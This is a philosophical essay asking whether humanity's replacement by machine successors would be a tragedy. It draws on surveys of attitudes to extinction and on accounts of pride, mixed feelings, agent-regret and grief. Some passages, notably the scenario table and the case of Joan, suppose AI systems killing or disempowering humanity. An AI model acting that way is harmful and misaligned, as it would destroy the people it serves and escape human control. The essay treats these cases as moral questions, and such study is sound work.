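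Humanity's case differs from the daughter's because, in the gentlest version, the people who would have missed out never exist. Anyone who believes in a remainder here therefore has to show that something can be a loss without being a loss to anyone. The Louvre example gives some support for this. The rescuers are right to save the visitors, but nobody thinks that saving them makes up for losing the paintings, and the loss seems to go beyond what it means for people who had planned to visit. Frick, who thinks that humanity has final value, can say the same of humanity, as can Cohen, with his bias towards keeping valuable things.

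Fanciullo, by contrast, argues that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. If he is right and the machines' lives go better than ours would have, a good succession resembles buying the book, and the last humans' sadness would be natural but misplaced. Whether their sadness would be warranted depends on whether humanity has value apart from the welfare of its members, so people can't settle this disagreement by pointing out how sad they would feel.

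Not every choice that involves a loss is tragic. Someone who orders the soup has to go without the salad, for example. Agamemnon's choice is tragic because the loss is so terrible, and perhaps also because he wrongs somebody whichever way he chooses. The end of all human life would surely be a large enough loss, if it is a loss at all. But if everyone had agreed to it, it might not wrong anybody, and then it would be tragic in a weaker sense than Agamemnon's choice.

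Recognising a remainder can change what people do. In "The Costs of Tragedy" (2000), Nussbaum distinguished the question of what to do from the question of whether any available choice is free of serious wrong. She credited Hegel with seeing that the second question is useful because people who ask it will look for a way to arrange things so that nobody has to face the same choice again. The father might suggest that the school film its plays. Similarly, people who thought that even a good succession would involve an irreplaceable loss would look harder for ways to have machines without losing humanity than people who thought there would be nothing to mourn.

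### Whether it matters when the end comes

Humanity will end some day anyway, and Lenman gives several arguments that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter when.

Lenman doubts that a later end to humanity would be better merely because more people would have lived. Hardly anyone thinks the world today would be better merely for having twice as many people in it, and he sees no reason to think differently when the extra people live in later centuries rather than on another continent. The misery of the last generation isn't a reason for delay either, because some generation will be the last whenever humanity ends, and delay only passes the misery on to a later one. He also doesn't think an early end would spoil human history as a missing last chapter spoils a novel, since history has no natural plot.

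Most utilitarians would reply that more happy people are better, wherever or whenever they live. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton objects that this view gives the wrong answer about bad futures. A huge dystopia could contain more happiness on balance than a small utopia, yet it would matter terribly if humanity missed out on the utopia but not if it missed out on the dystopia. But Frick's comparison of trillions of lives lived all at once with trillions lived in succession also counts against Lenman, because it suggests that time matters to us in a way that space does not.

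Lenman's point about plot is open to doubt too. *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. A life has no natural plot either, but it is sad if a woman dies a month before finishing the boat she has spent ten years building. On this view, an early end is worse than a late one even if the timing makes no difference to happiness. This reason to regret extinction weakens as we get more done, and it would also be weaker if machines could finish the business for us.

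Lenman thinks it reasonable for people alive at the time to want successors, but his comparison with children suggests that this wish has limits. He thinks a couple take a reasonable wish too far if they would have a child however badly its life was likely to go. It would be wrong to bring many people into the world knowing that they would suffer, though not to expose them to the ordinary risks of being human. If the last few generations could foresee only misery for their descendants, they should give up their wish for successors.

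On Lenman's view, a good succession could be a tragedy for the humans who saw it coming but not for the universe. If the wish for successors is what matters, though, a machine historian who read about us with interest a million years later might partly satisfy it.

### How bad people judge extinction to be

Philosophers often appeal to what most people would think about extinction, and psychologists have now asked. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, began with 183 Americans, of whom 78 per cent said that human extinction would be bad. They then adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes:

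- A: no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people.
- C: a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone.

Those who put A first and C last then said whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. Going from A to B adds four times as many deaths as going from B to C, but humanity could recover from B, while C ends its future for good. Parfit thought the difference between B and C was much greater, and expected most people to disagree. Schubert and colleagues count someone who agrees with Parfit as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

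They also varied the story. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people infertile but killed nobody. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would have an extremely long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died, even if it first had to recover from B. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

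| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | — | — |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | — | — |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | — | — |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855, the Oxford one 196 and the last group 71. The shares exclude people who didn't rank A best and C worst, who made up between 7 and 34 per cent of each group. If we counted all of them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures would fall from 23 to 19 per cent for the basic version and from 77 to 67 per cent for the very good future, so the gap would narrow only from 54 to 48 percentage points.

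Parfit was right about what most people would say. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims, and that near-extinction has almost as many victims as extinction. The British results for the infertility version support this explanation, since the share doubled when nobody died. In the United States the rise was smaller and could have been chance. The infertility version is also the closest to humanity dying out, but it isn't very close, because the catastrophe makes people infertile without giving them a choice.

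The largest shares come from the version with a very good future, which suggests that people mourn the lost future more than the species. In the first study, too, participants who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. If people valued humanity simply for existing, the happiness of future people shouldn't matter so much. But participants who read about the very good future also read that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever if everyone died, and some may have been reacting to that. Some people also thought that losing the last zebras was especially bad, presumably without imagining a very good future for zebras, so at least some people seem to care about a species as such.

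The experiments can't show what people would think about machine successors, because every version with human victims describes what Torres, in Salon, calls final extinction, in which nobody follows us. Humanity and the good future disappear together, so a person who would miss only humanity gives the same answer as a person who would miss only the good future.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, come a little closer to this question by asking about people's reasons. Between 66 and 70 per cent of their American and Chinese participants said extinction within a hundred years would be bad. About 7 per cent of the Americans and 9 per cent of the Chinese said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were that all human progress would be lost, that we would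 fail in our duty to protect future generations, and that people would die in pain.

A good succession would remove the last of these reasons, and perhaps also the first if the machines built on our progress. The duty to future generations is harder to assess, because if people freely stopped having children, there would be no later generation to protect. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so their answers mainly concern machines that kill us rather than outlast us. On average, though, they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. This is some evidence that many people would see even the gentlest extinction as a loss.

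### Asking about replacement directly

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked website visitors which of Tegmark's twelve futures they preferred, including ones in which AI replaces humanity. Anyone could take part, and the survey promoted his book, so the respondents were probably much more interested in AI than the average person. The wording was also leading. In Conn's summary, the "Descendants" future already includes parental pride, so people who chose it couldn't say that they liked the machines but doubted they would feel proud.

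Other research examines what people think machines deserve. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI, part of a study that has tracked American opinion since 2021. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants imagined robots indistinguishable from humans in body and mind. Some participants also read that the robots' parts wore out over time or that the robots died from dangerous work. All participants rated their moral concern for the robots. Such research could show whether people would sympathise with a successor, but not whether they would want one to replace them.

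Americans also seem wary of the technology that a succession would need. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a national poll in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A machine that had taken over from humanity would hardly be controllable. But the respondents may have feared for their lives without considering whether it would be sad for even a kind successor to replace us. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, so it would be good for a neutral pollster to repeat the poll.

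A better survey would keep humanity's ending the same and vary only what comes after. Every participant would read that people had freely stopped having children. Some would then read that nothing replaced humanity, some that machines without feelings did, and some that happy machines did. If participants found the last story much less sad than the other two, that would suggest that they mourn the loss of future happy lives. Any sadness they still felt about that story would probably be for humanity itself.

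### The three senses applied

Whether a good succession would be a tragedy also depends on how it happens. In every case in the table below, the successors are sentient and do well, so any tragedy must lie in what happens to us.

| Scenario | A very bad event? | A fall through our own mistake? | A collision of justified claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Yes. Billions of people lose the rest of their lives, and the machines' happiness doesn't repay them. | Yes, if well-meaning builders misjudged the machines. If they knew the danger and gambled with other people's lives, it is closer to a crime. | No. Even if the machines have a right to exist, it doesn't include a right to kill people who have done them no harm. |
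| Dying out | Disputed. Nobody dies early, so it is very bad only if humanity matters apart from welfare. | Not usually, since people who choose freely and know the facts have made no mistake. | Yes, if humanity's survival has a claim on us. Couples may decide whether to have children, and others may rightly want humanity to last. |
| Disempowerment | It depends on how people live. A comfortable life without a say is a loss, but few would compare it to a massacre. | Very likely. People could hand over one sensible task after another and find too late that they can't take them back. | Yes, if machines govern much better than people do. People have a claim to good government and also a claim to govern themselves. |
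| Transformation | Not if people survive the change. If a copied mind is a different person, everyone who uploads has died. | Yes, if they were wrong about surviving. Like Oedipus, they would have killed without knowing it, though perhaps nobody would ever find out. | Possibly. Some people want to become something new, and those who want to stay human need other humans to live among. |

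## How pride in a creation can stand beside regret at one's own end

Even people who thought a good succession was a tragedy might be proud of their successors. The last humans could be proud of a kind and gifted machine civilisation because people had started it, and still grieve that no more people would follow them. Whether both feelings would be fitting depends on what each is about.

### What pride requires

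In *Of Pride and Humility*, part of Book II of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume describes a man who is vain about his beautiful house. Hume thought such pride requires the house to be both beautiful and the man's own. A stranger's beautiful house might please him but wouldn't make him proud. If his own house became ugly, he would feel what Hume calls humility, the painful opposite of pride.

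Being proud of something requires a closer connection to it than enjoying it does. Everybody at a splendid dinner can enjoy it, but only the host can be proud of it. Hume also thought that we are proud only of things that few other people have. Someone who recovers from a long illness is delighted to be healthy but seldom boasts of it, because so many others are healthy too.

Gabriele Taylor refined this account in *Pride, Shame, and Guilt* (1985). She describes the tie as "belonging", a term she uses broadly enough to include a man's house, sense of humour, country and achievements. She also thinks a proud person must believe that her worth is greater because this good thing belongs to her. Hume treats pride as a pleasure that certain causes produce, but Taylor includes this belief in pride itself. Since the belief may be false, a proud person can be wrong about whether the thing does her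 credit.

Jessica Isserow (2025), in *Pride and Investment*, objects that a daughter can be proud of her father for losing ten kilograms without thinking any better of herself. Isserow argues that we feel proud when someone we are invested in shows a quality we value. Being invested in someone roughly means caring about them for their own sake, being willing to give them time and attention, and counting them as part of who we are.

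Isserow imagines two fathers whose sons help to develop a Covid vaccine. One ignored a letter telling him he had a son and gave the boy no thought for thirty years. The other could not meet his son because the boy's mother forbade it, so he watched him in disguise at playgrounds, sports days and graduations. Neither man helped his son, but the second father's pride is much easier to understand.

This account fits the comparison of machines to children, because makers could be proud of the machines without being proud of themselves. It also implies that some people who might expect to feel proud would not really be feeling pride. Isserow points out that someone who has bet heavily on another person's success is really invested in winning the bet. A shareholder who follows an AI company's results closely may be in the same position.

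### Whether AI is good, and whose work it is

Hume, Taylor and Isserow agree that we are proud only of what we think good in some way. A successor "we can be proud of", in Scott Alexander's phrase, would therefore need the qualities its makers admired. People could be proud of a brilliant machine that felt nothing, as a town might be proud of its cathedral clock, but they would be mistaken to be proud of how much the machine cared about them.

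It is harder to say whose work AI is, because thousands of people may work on one system. An engineer might spend two years on the part that stops it from explaining how to make nerve gas, and that seems enough for some pride. A mason who carved a row of angels can be proud of them, and a little proud of the cathedral, even if another mason would have carved them had he fallen ill.

Most people contribute to AI only by having written things that companies use to train their systems. In Hume's terms, a woman who wrote a blog about jam is like a guest who discovers that the host made dinner partly with vegetables from her garden. She may enjoy the meal, or be annoyed that nobody asked her, but she isn't the host. She also shares this tie with nearly everyone who has written online. Isserow thinks Hume was too strict about whether we can be proud of things many others share, since plenty of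 people have a driving licence and can still be proud of getting one. But each of them had to pass a test, whereas the blogger never set out to make a machine.

Taylor's idea of belonging may be too generous to her. Isserow quotes the philosopher Jeremy Fischer, who complains that, on Taylor's account, even the property of living in the same world as Mark Rothko's paintings belongs to him. Living in the century when AI was invented would give people about as much reason for pride as sharing a world with those paintings.

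The blogger could more plausibly be proud of other people. Isserow was proud of her fellow Australians when their country legalised same-sex marriage. She is not especially invested in them, but she values marriage equality greatly. Similarly, if machines cured the blogger's sister of a terrible disease, the blogger might be proud of humanity for having made them, without claiming any credit herself.

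Earlier AI systems also help to build later ones, so the human share of the work may shrink with each generation. A piano teacher can be proud when her pupil gives a concert, and perhaps when her pupil's pupil does. If a pupil forty generations of teachers later wins a competition using a technique she wouldn't recognise, she has little to be proud of, though she could be glad. If earlier machines had designed our successors, most people would probably be in her position, and those machines, if they could feel pride, might have a better claim to it than we would.

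### Being glad and sad about the same thing

Hume thought nobody could be proud and humble at the same time. In his view, someone with reasons for both feels them by turns, or the stronger cancels the weaker and only the difference remains. If pride and grief cancelled out like this, someone with slightly more reason for pride than for grief would feel slightly proud and not sad at all.

Patricia Greenspan's "A Case of Mixed Feelings" (1980) gives a good reason to doubt that opposed feelings always work like this. In her example, a person loses a competition to a friend and is both glad that he won and sad that she lost. Greenspan argued that feeling both need not be irrational. In Bill Wringe's version, from *Ambivalence for Cognitivists*, Patricia and her colleague Ian both hoped to head their department. Wringe adds that if Patricia felt only one of the two emotions, she would be failing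 to acknowledge either Ian's claims or her own.

She can be both glad and sad that Ian won, because his win is good in one respect and bad in another. It is good that he got an honour he deserved, and bad that she didn't get the job she wanted. Her feelings look contradictory if we take them to mean that his win is good and that it is bad, without saying in what respect.

Robert Zaborowski (2019), in *Revisiting Mixed Feelings*, thinks the two feelings have different objects, since Patricia is glad about Ian as her friend and sad about Ian as her rival. He doubts that such feelings are mixed at all. They may only seem mixed, as thin black and white stripes can look grey from a distance.

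Pride in machine successors and grief for humanity can be even easier to separate than Patricia's feelings. She is both glad and sad about a single result, because only one person could have the job. If people stopped having children for reasons unrelated to AI, the last humans would be proud of the machines and sad about humanity's end, like a man who is proud of his daughter's degree and sad about his failing eyesight. But if the machines did well by taking what humans would otherwise have had, the last humans would be glad and sad about the same result, as Patricia is.

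Two feelings can be consistent without both being fitting. Zaborowski also discusses a passage in which Don Quixote rides home sad about his defeat and joyful because he expects his beloved Dulcinea to be freed from her enchantment soon. His sadness is fitting because he did lose, but his joy is not, because his squire invented the enchantment. Someone who mourned humanity but took comfort in the supposed happiness of machines that felt nothing would make the same mistake.

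Wringe asks why mixed feelings still feel like a conflict if the judgements behind them are compatible. He borrows an answer from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who thought an emotion also involves a judgement about how to respond. Patricia's gladness makes it seem appropriate to cheer and her disappointment makes it seem appropriate to weep, but she can't easily do both.

The conflict returns when somebody has to act. Patricia can go to Ian's party and cry when she gets home, but if she had held the deciding vote, she could not have given the job to both of them. The last humans could also hold a kind of wake, where they praised the machines and wept for the species. But a government deciding whether to pay people to have more children would have to choose. It couldn't settle the question just by knowing that pride and grief were both fitting, and either choice might leave a moral remainder.

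Greenspan did not think this sort of conflict is always something to lament. According to Wringe, she suggested that a mature person may recognise that two good things are incompatible and see this as part of the richness of life. That is easier to accept in Patricia's case than in the case of human extinction, because she can still apply for another job.

### Regret for what one has done

In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that no bystander feels, however upset the bystander is, because he killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret, the regret a person feels about what they themselves brought about. Other people will rightly tell the driver that he is not to blame, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too readily.

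The driver surely wishes the accident had never happened, but regret doesn't always include a wish to have acted differently. Williams thought regret involves wishing things had been otherwise, for example that one had never had to make the choice. The father who missed his daughter's play to help a stranger would do the same again, but can still wish the stranger had not collapsed that day. Someone who helped to build our successors could regret humanity's end without wishing she had chosen another career.

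### Being glad of what one loves

Affection for the successors would complicate this regret. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given him a better start. Her friends have good reason to advise her to wait, but once her son is born, she loves him and is glad that he exists.

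R. Jay Wallace draws a troubling conclusion from such cases in *The View from Here* (2013). He uses "affirm" to mean being glad on balance, looking back, that something happened or exists. The mother affirms her son's life, and he could not have existed if she had waited. So her love for him seems to commit her to affirming her decision to have him at fourteen. She can still see that the decision was bad, but she can't wish on balance that she had made a better one.

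Wallace thinks the problem affects nearly everyone. Most of us love people or projects that would not exist without some past injustice. For instance, if a man's grandparents met as refugees from a war and he is glad to be alive, he seems committed to affirming the war.

If Wallace is right, anyone who came to love our successors would have to affirm whatever their existence depended on, which might include reckless competition between companies. But she would not have to affirm the end of humanity unless the machines' existence depended on that too. People have to build the machines, but they don't have to die out for the machines to exist. She could be glad of the machines and still deeply wish that humans had survived alongside them.

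The case would be different if engineers had made machines capable of affection only because so few young people were left to look after the old. Wallace's argument would then commit her to being glad, on balance, of the shortage of children, because the machines she loved would not exist without it.

Loving someone may not commit us to being glad, on balance, about the events that led to their existence. Suppose a widower remarries and has a daughter, who would never have existed if his first wife had lived. He adores the girl. If somebody asks whether he is glad on balance that his first wife died, he might reasonably refuse to answer, and we would probably think better of him for it. He can love his daughter without deciding whether a world with her is better than one in which his first wife is alive. In the same way, a person might love the machines and have no overall preference about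 the history that produced them.

Even if the last humans would be glad of their successors, that may be a poor reason to create them. Elizabeth Harman made the general point in a 2009 article on what she calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Such reasoning is often sound, as when someone makes herself go to the dentist. But the girl in Parfit's example could also reason that if she has a baby now, she will love him and be glad she had him, so she should have him now. She may be right that she will be glad, but that is no reason to have him now rather than wait. She would be glad because she loved that particular child, and she would presumably love a child she had at twenty-five just as much.

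An engineer could make the same mistake by arguing that people will be glad of our successors once they get to know them. That may well be true, but if nobody builds the successors and humanity continues, people will be glad of their human great-grandchildren instead. An engineer could also design machines to be lovable, or to be grateful that they exist, but their gratitude would be better evidence of how they were designed than of whether building them was a good idea.

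### Two makers

How pride and regret combine depends on what the makers did and what happened afterwards. Suppose Ruth belongs to the last human generation because, for two centuries, people have freely chosen to have few children or none. She has spent her career helping to build the machines that will outlast humanity, and they are sentient, kind and funny. In another case, Joan worked just as hard, but her machines are killing everyone and she has about an hour to live.

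Ruth can fittingly be proud if the machines are as good as they seem and she really did some of the work. She can also fittingly grieve, at least if humanity has some value beyond the welfare of its members. Whether she should feel agent-regret depends on why people stopped having children. If they simply wanted to do other things, she is a bystander to the end of humanity. But if many of them stayed single because her machines were such good company, she is more like the lorry driver, because she had a part in it even though she did nothing wrong.

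Ruth might feel guilty even if the outcome were good. Perhaps, when she was young, she thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the machines would kill everybody, and she switched them on anyway. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has been lucky, but he should still be ashamed. Ruth could be proud of how the machines turned out and guilty about the gamble. These feelings concern different things, so Hume would be wrong to expect one simply to cancel part of the other.

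Joan has much less to be proud of. Isserow thinks an "omnicidal villain" can feel proud as she brings the apocalypse closer, but shouldn't. Joan is no villain, and a design she worked on may have been brilliant. Isserow notes that some philosophers would separate whether pride is fitting from whether it is morally objectionable to feel it. On that view, Joan's pride in the design might be accurate and still indecent, like laughing at a good joke during a funeral. Any pride she took in the machines as humanity's heirs would rest on a mistake about what they were like.

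Joan might still love her machines. In another of Wringe's examples, Ximene is in love with Rodrigo when he accidentally kills her father, and she comes to hate him but still loves him. But Joan could not reasonably be glad on balance that her machines existed. In the same way, a mother may visit her son in prison every week and still wish, for the sake of the people he murdered, that she had never had him.

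Whether Joan should feel guilt or only agent-regret depends on what she knew and how careful she was. If she had checked everything she reasonably could and nobody could have foreseen what happened, she is like the lorry driver, though the harm is unimaginably greater. If she had known that the machines might be dangerous and pressed on to meet a deadline, she is like a driver who knew his brakes were worn, and guilt would be fitting rather than mere regret. Few people who build advanced AI could honestly claim that the possibility of disaster never occurred to them.

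Even if a rival company would have built the machines had Joan refused, that wouldn't excuse her, just as a driver with bad brakes isn't excused because other lorries have bad brakes too. Nor does it help much that thousands of people worked on the system, since guilt doesn't shrink as more people share it. But people who contributed only by writing something have very little to feel guilty about. The jam blogger had too small a part in the machines to be proud of them if they turned out well, and for the same reason she would hardly be to blame if they killed everyone.

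### Grieving in advance

Human grief for humanity has to come before the last humans die. Joan's victims have little or no time for it, while Ruth's generation has decades. Afterwards, the machines might grieve for us if they were sentient and had known us.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, argues that it can be reasonable to grieve a loss before it happens, and to grieve a loss that is good on balance. He is writing about the end of work, not extinction. Since the release of ChatGPT, he has had fits of dread about once a week at the thought that everybody will lose their job. He compares the loss he expects with the slow death of the dialects in an Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have words for chestnuts at every stage, such as *tetighe* when boiled, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name.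 Young people now drive up too fast to use the names. The old people are sad about this, but he doesn't hear them wishing to go back fifty years, when they were less sure of getting a meal.

Lederman doesn't grieve for everything that machines replace. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi that he had calculated by hand, almost 200 of them wrong. He also spent years on a table that by the 1940s a machine could produce in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. He thinks losing needed work would be more like losing the dialects, because work is part of who many people are.

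If that is what makes a loss worth grieving, humanity's end would easily qualify. But the valley is a more comforting example than Ruth's world, because the young people who left for better lives are the old people's own grandchildren. Ruth's generation has no grandchildren, so the valley would console her only if she already thought of the machines as family.

Grief seems fitting before a loss happens if the loss is already settled, though someone might object that only fear is fitting until then. If a man has an incurable illness, his daughter doesn't have to wait for the funeral to grieve. If doctors could still cure him, mourning him would be a mistake, and a dangerous one if it made her stop looking for treatment. If Ruth's generation is too old to have children, its grief is like the daughter's. People alive today don't know that humanity's end is settled, so they have more reason to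 be afraid than to grieve.

### Whether the dead lose anything

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we never exist at the same time as our own death. If he was right, Ruth's grief looks confused, because nobody will be left to miss anything once the last human has died.

The usual reply is that people can suffer a loss without noticing it. Thomas Nagel argued in "Death" (1970) that a man whose friends betray and mock him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. Likewise, a nine-year-old who dies when Joan's machines take over loses the seventy years she would have had, even if there is no moment after her death when she minds.

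This reply works less well for Ruth's generation, whose members live out their full lives. Epicurus may be right that they lose little by being the last, but Ruth can regret humanity's end without grieving for the dead or for herself. A woman who loves a wood can be sad to learn that someone will fell it a year after she dies, and Samuel Scheffler's thought experiments suggest that people care about humanity's future in much the same way.

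Anyone who uses Epicurus's argument to dismiss regret will also find it hard to justify pride. If nothing that happens after our deaths can matter to us, it can't matter to us that our successors cure diseases, write symphonies and settle the galaxy. People who hope to die happy because their machines will do great things are therefore assuming that Epicurus was wrong. On his view, Ruth could be proud only of what the machines had done so far.

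### Why humanity is not like an ageing parent

Ruth's position seems different from that of an old woman who is sorry to be dying and proud of the daughter who will survive her. We admire the old woman partly because she can't prevent her death, which her daughter didn't cause and which would have come even if she had no daughter. If she had a treatable illness but calmly accepted death because her daughter would carry on the family business, we would stop admiring her and try to get her medical help.

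Hans Moravec compared machines with children, but unlike a parent's death, the end of humanity might be avoidable, and the machines might cause it. Humanity can't last forever, but neither can a woman of forty, and that is no consolation to her if her illness is curable. Nobody knows whether humanity is young or old, because a species has no normal lifespan.

Ruth's generation is more like a couple who close their restaurant and give the keys to a former apprentice. They could have carried on, and some of their customers wish they had, but they chose to stop, so nobody needs to rescue them. They may still cry on the last night, and be proud a month later when they read a good review of the new place.

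### Moravec's calm and Hofstadter's dread

Moravec expected machines to displace humanity and was calm about it. Douglas Hofstadter, who organised a Stanford debate that Moravec took part in, has come to feel very differently. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *3 Endings More Poetic Than AI Wiping Us Out*, Alberto Romero writes that Hofstadter had long doubted that brute-force computing could reveal anything about the essence of being human. The chess computer Deep Blue first shook this belief when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In an interview quoted in the essay, Hofstadter said that AI now made him feel "extremely inferior". He didn't want to say that humans deserved to be eclipsed, but it almost felt that way to him, "because we're so imperfect and so fallible".

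Hofstadter fears death, but he also worries that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. Lederman, who reports this worry, says he feels closest to Hofstadter. Lederman understands enough of science and art to feel he has a small part in them, and he expects to lose this feeling if machines do work he can't follow at all.

Hume's account helps explain why the two men react so differently to the same prospect. A beautiful new house makes its owner proud, but it may make his neighbour think less of his own house. Moravec had built robots since childhood, so he could think of the marvellous machines he imagined as partly his. Hofstadter compares himself with them and feels small.

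Hofstadter may well be right that machines know more than he does and think faster. That could make his sense of inferiority fitting, but it wouldn't mean that anyone deserves to be eclipsed. Shanks was much slower and less reliable than a machine, but he didn't deserve to have his mornings wasted. Humanity's faults wouldn't make its end less sad for the people who loved it, just as it isn't a mistake to mourn a man who had a bad temper and a poor memory.

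A reader who commented on the essay was more cheerful. He wrote that we already have the "key bragging rights", because our species started it all, and that Hofstadter's lament sounds a bit like whining. But most of us had no part in building AI, and our pride in it resembles that of the men Hume described, who boast of a great feast at which they were only guests. Moravec had a better claim to be proud because he helped develop the technology, but since he didn't expect humanity to survive it, he ought to have been concerned with more than the achievement.
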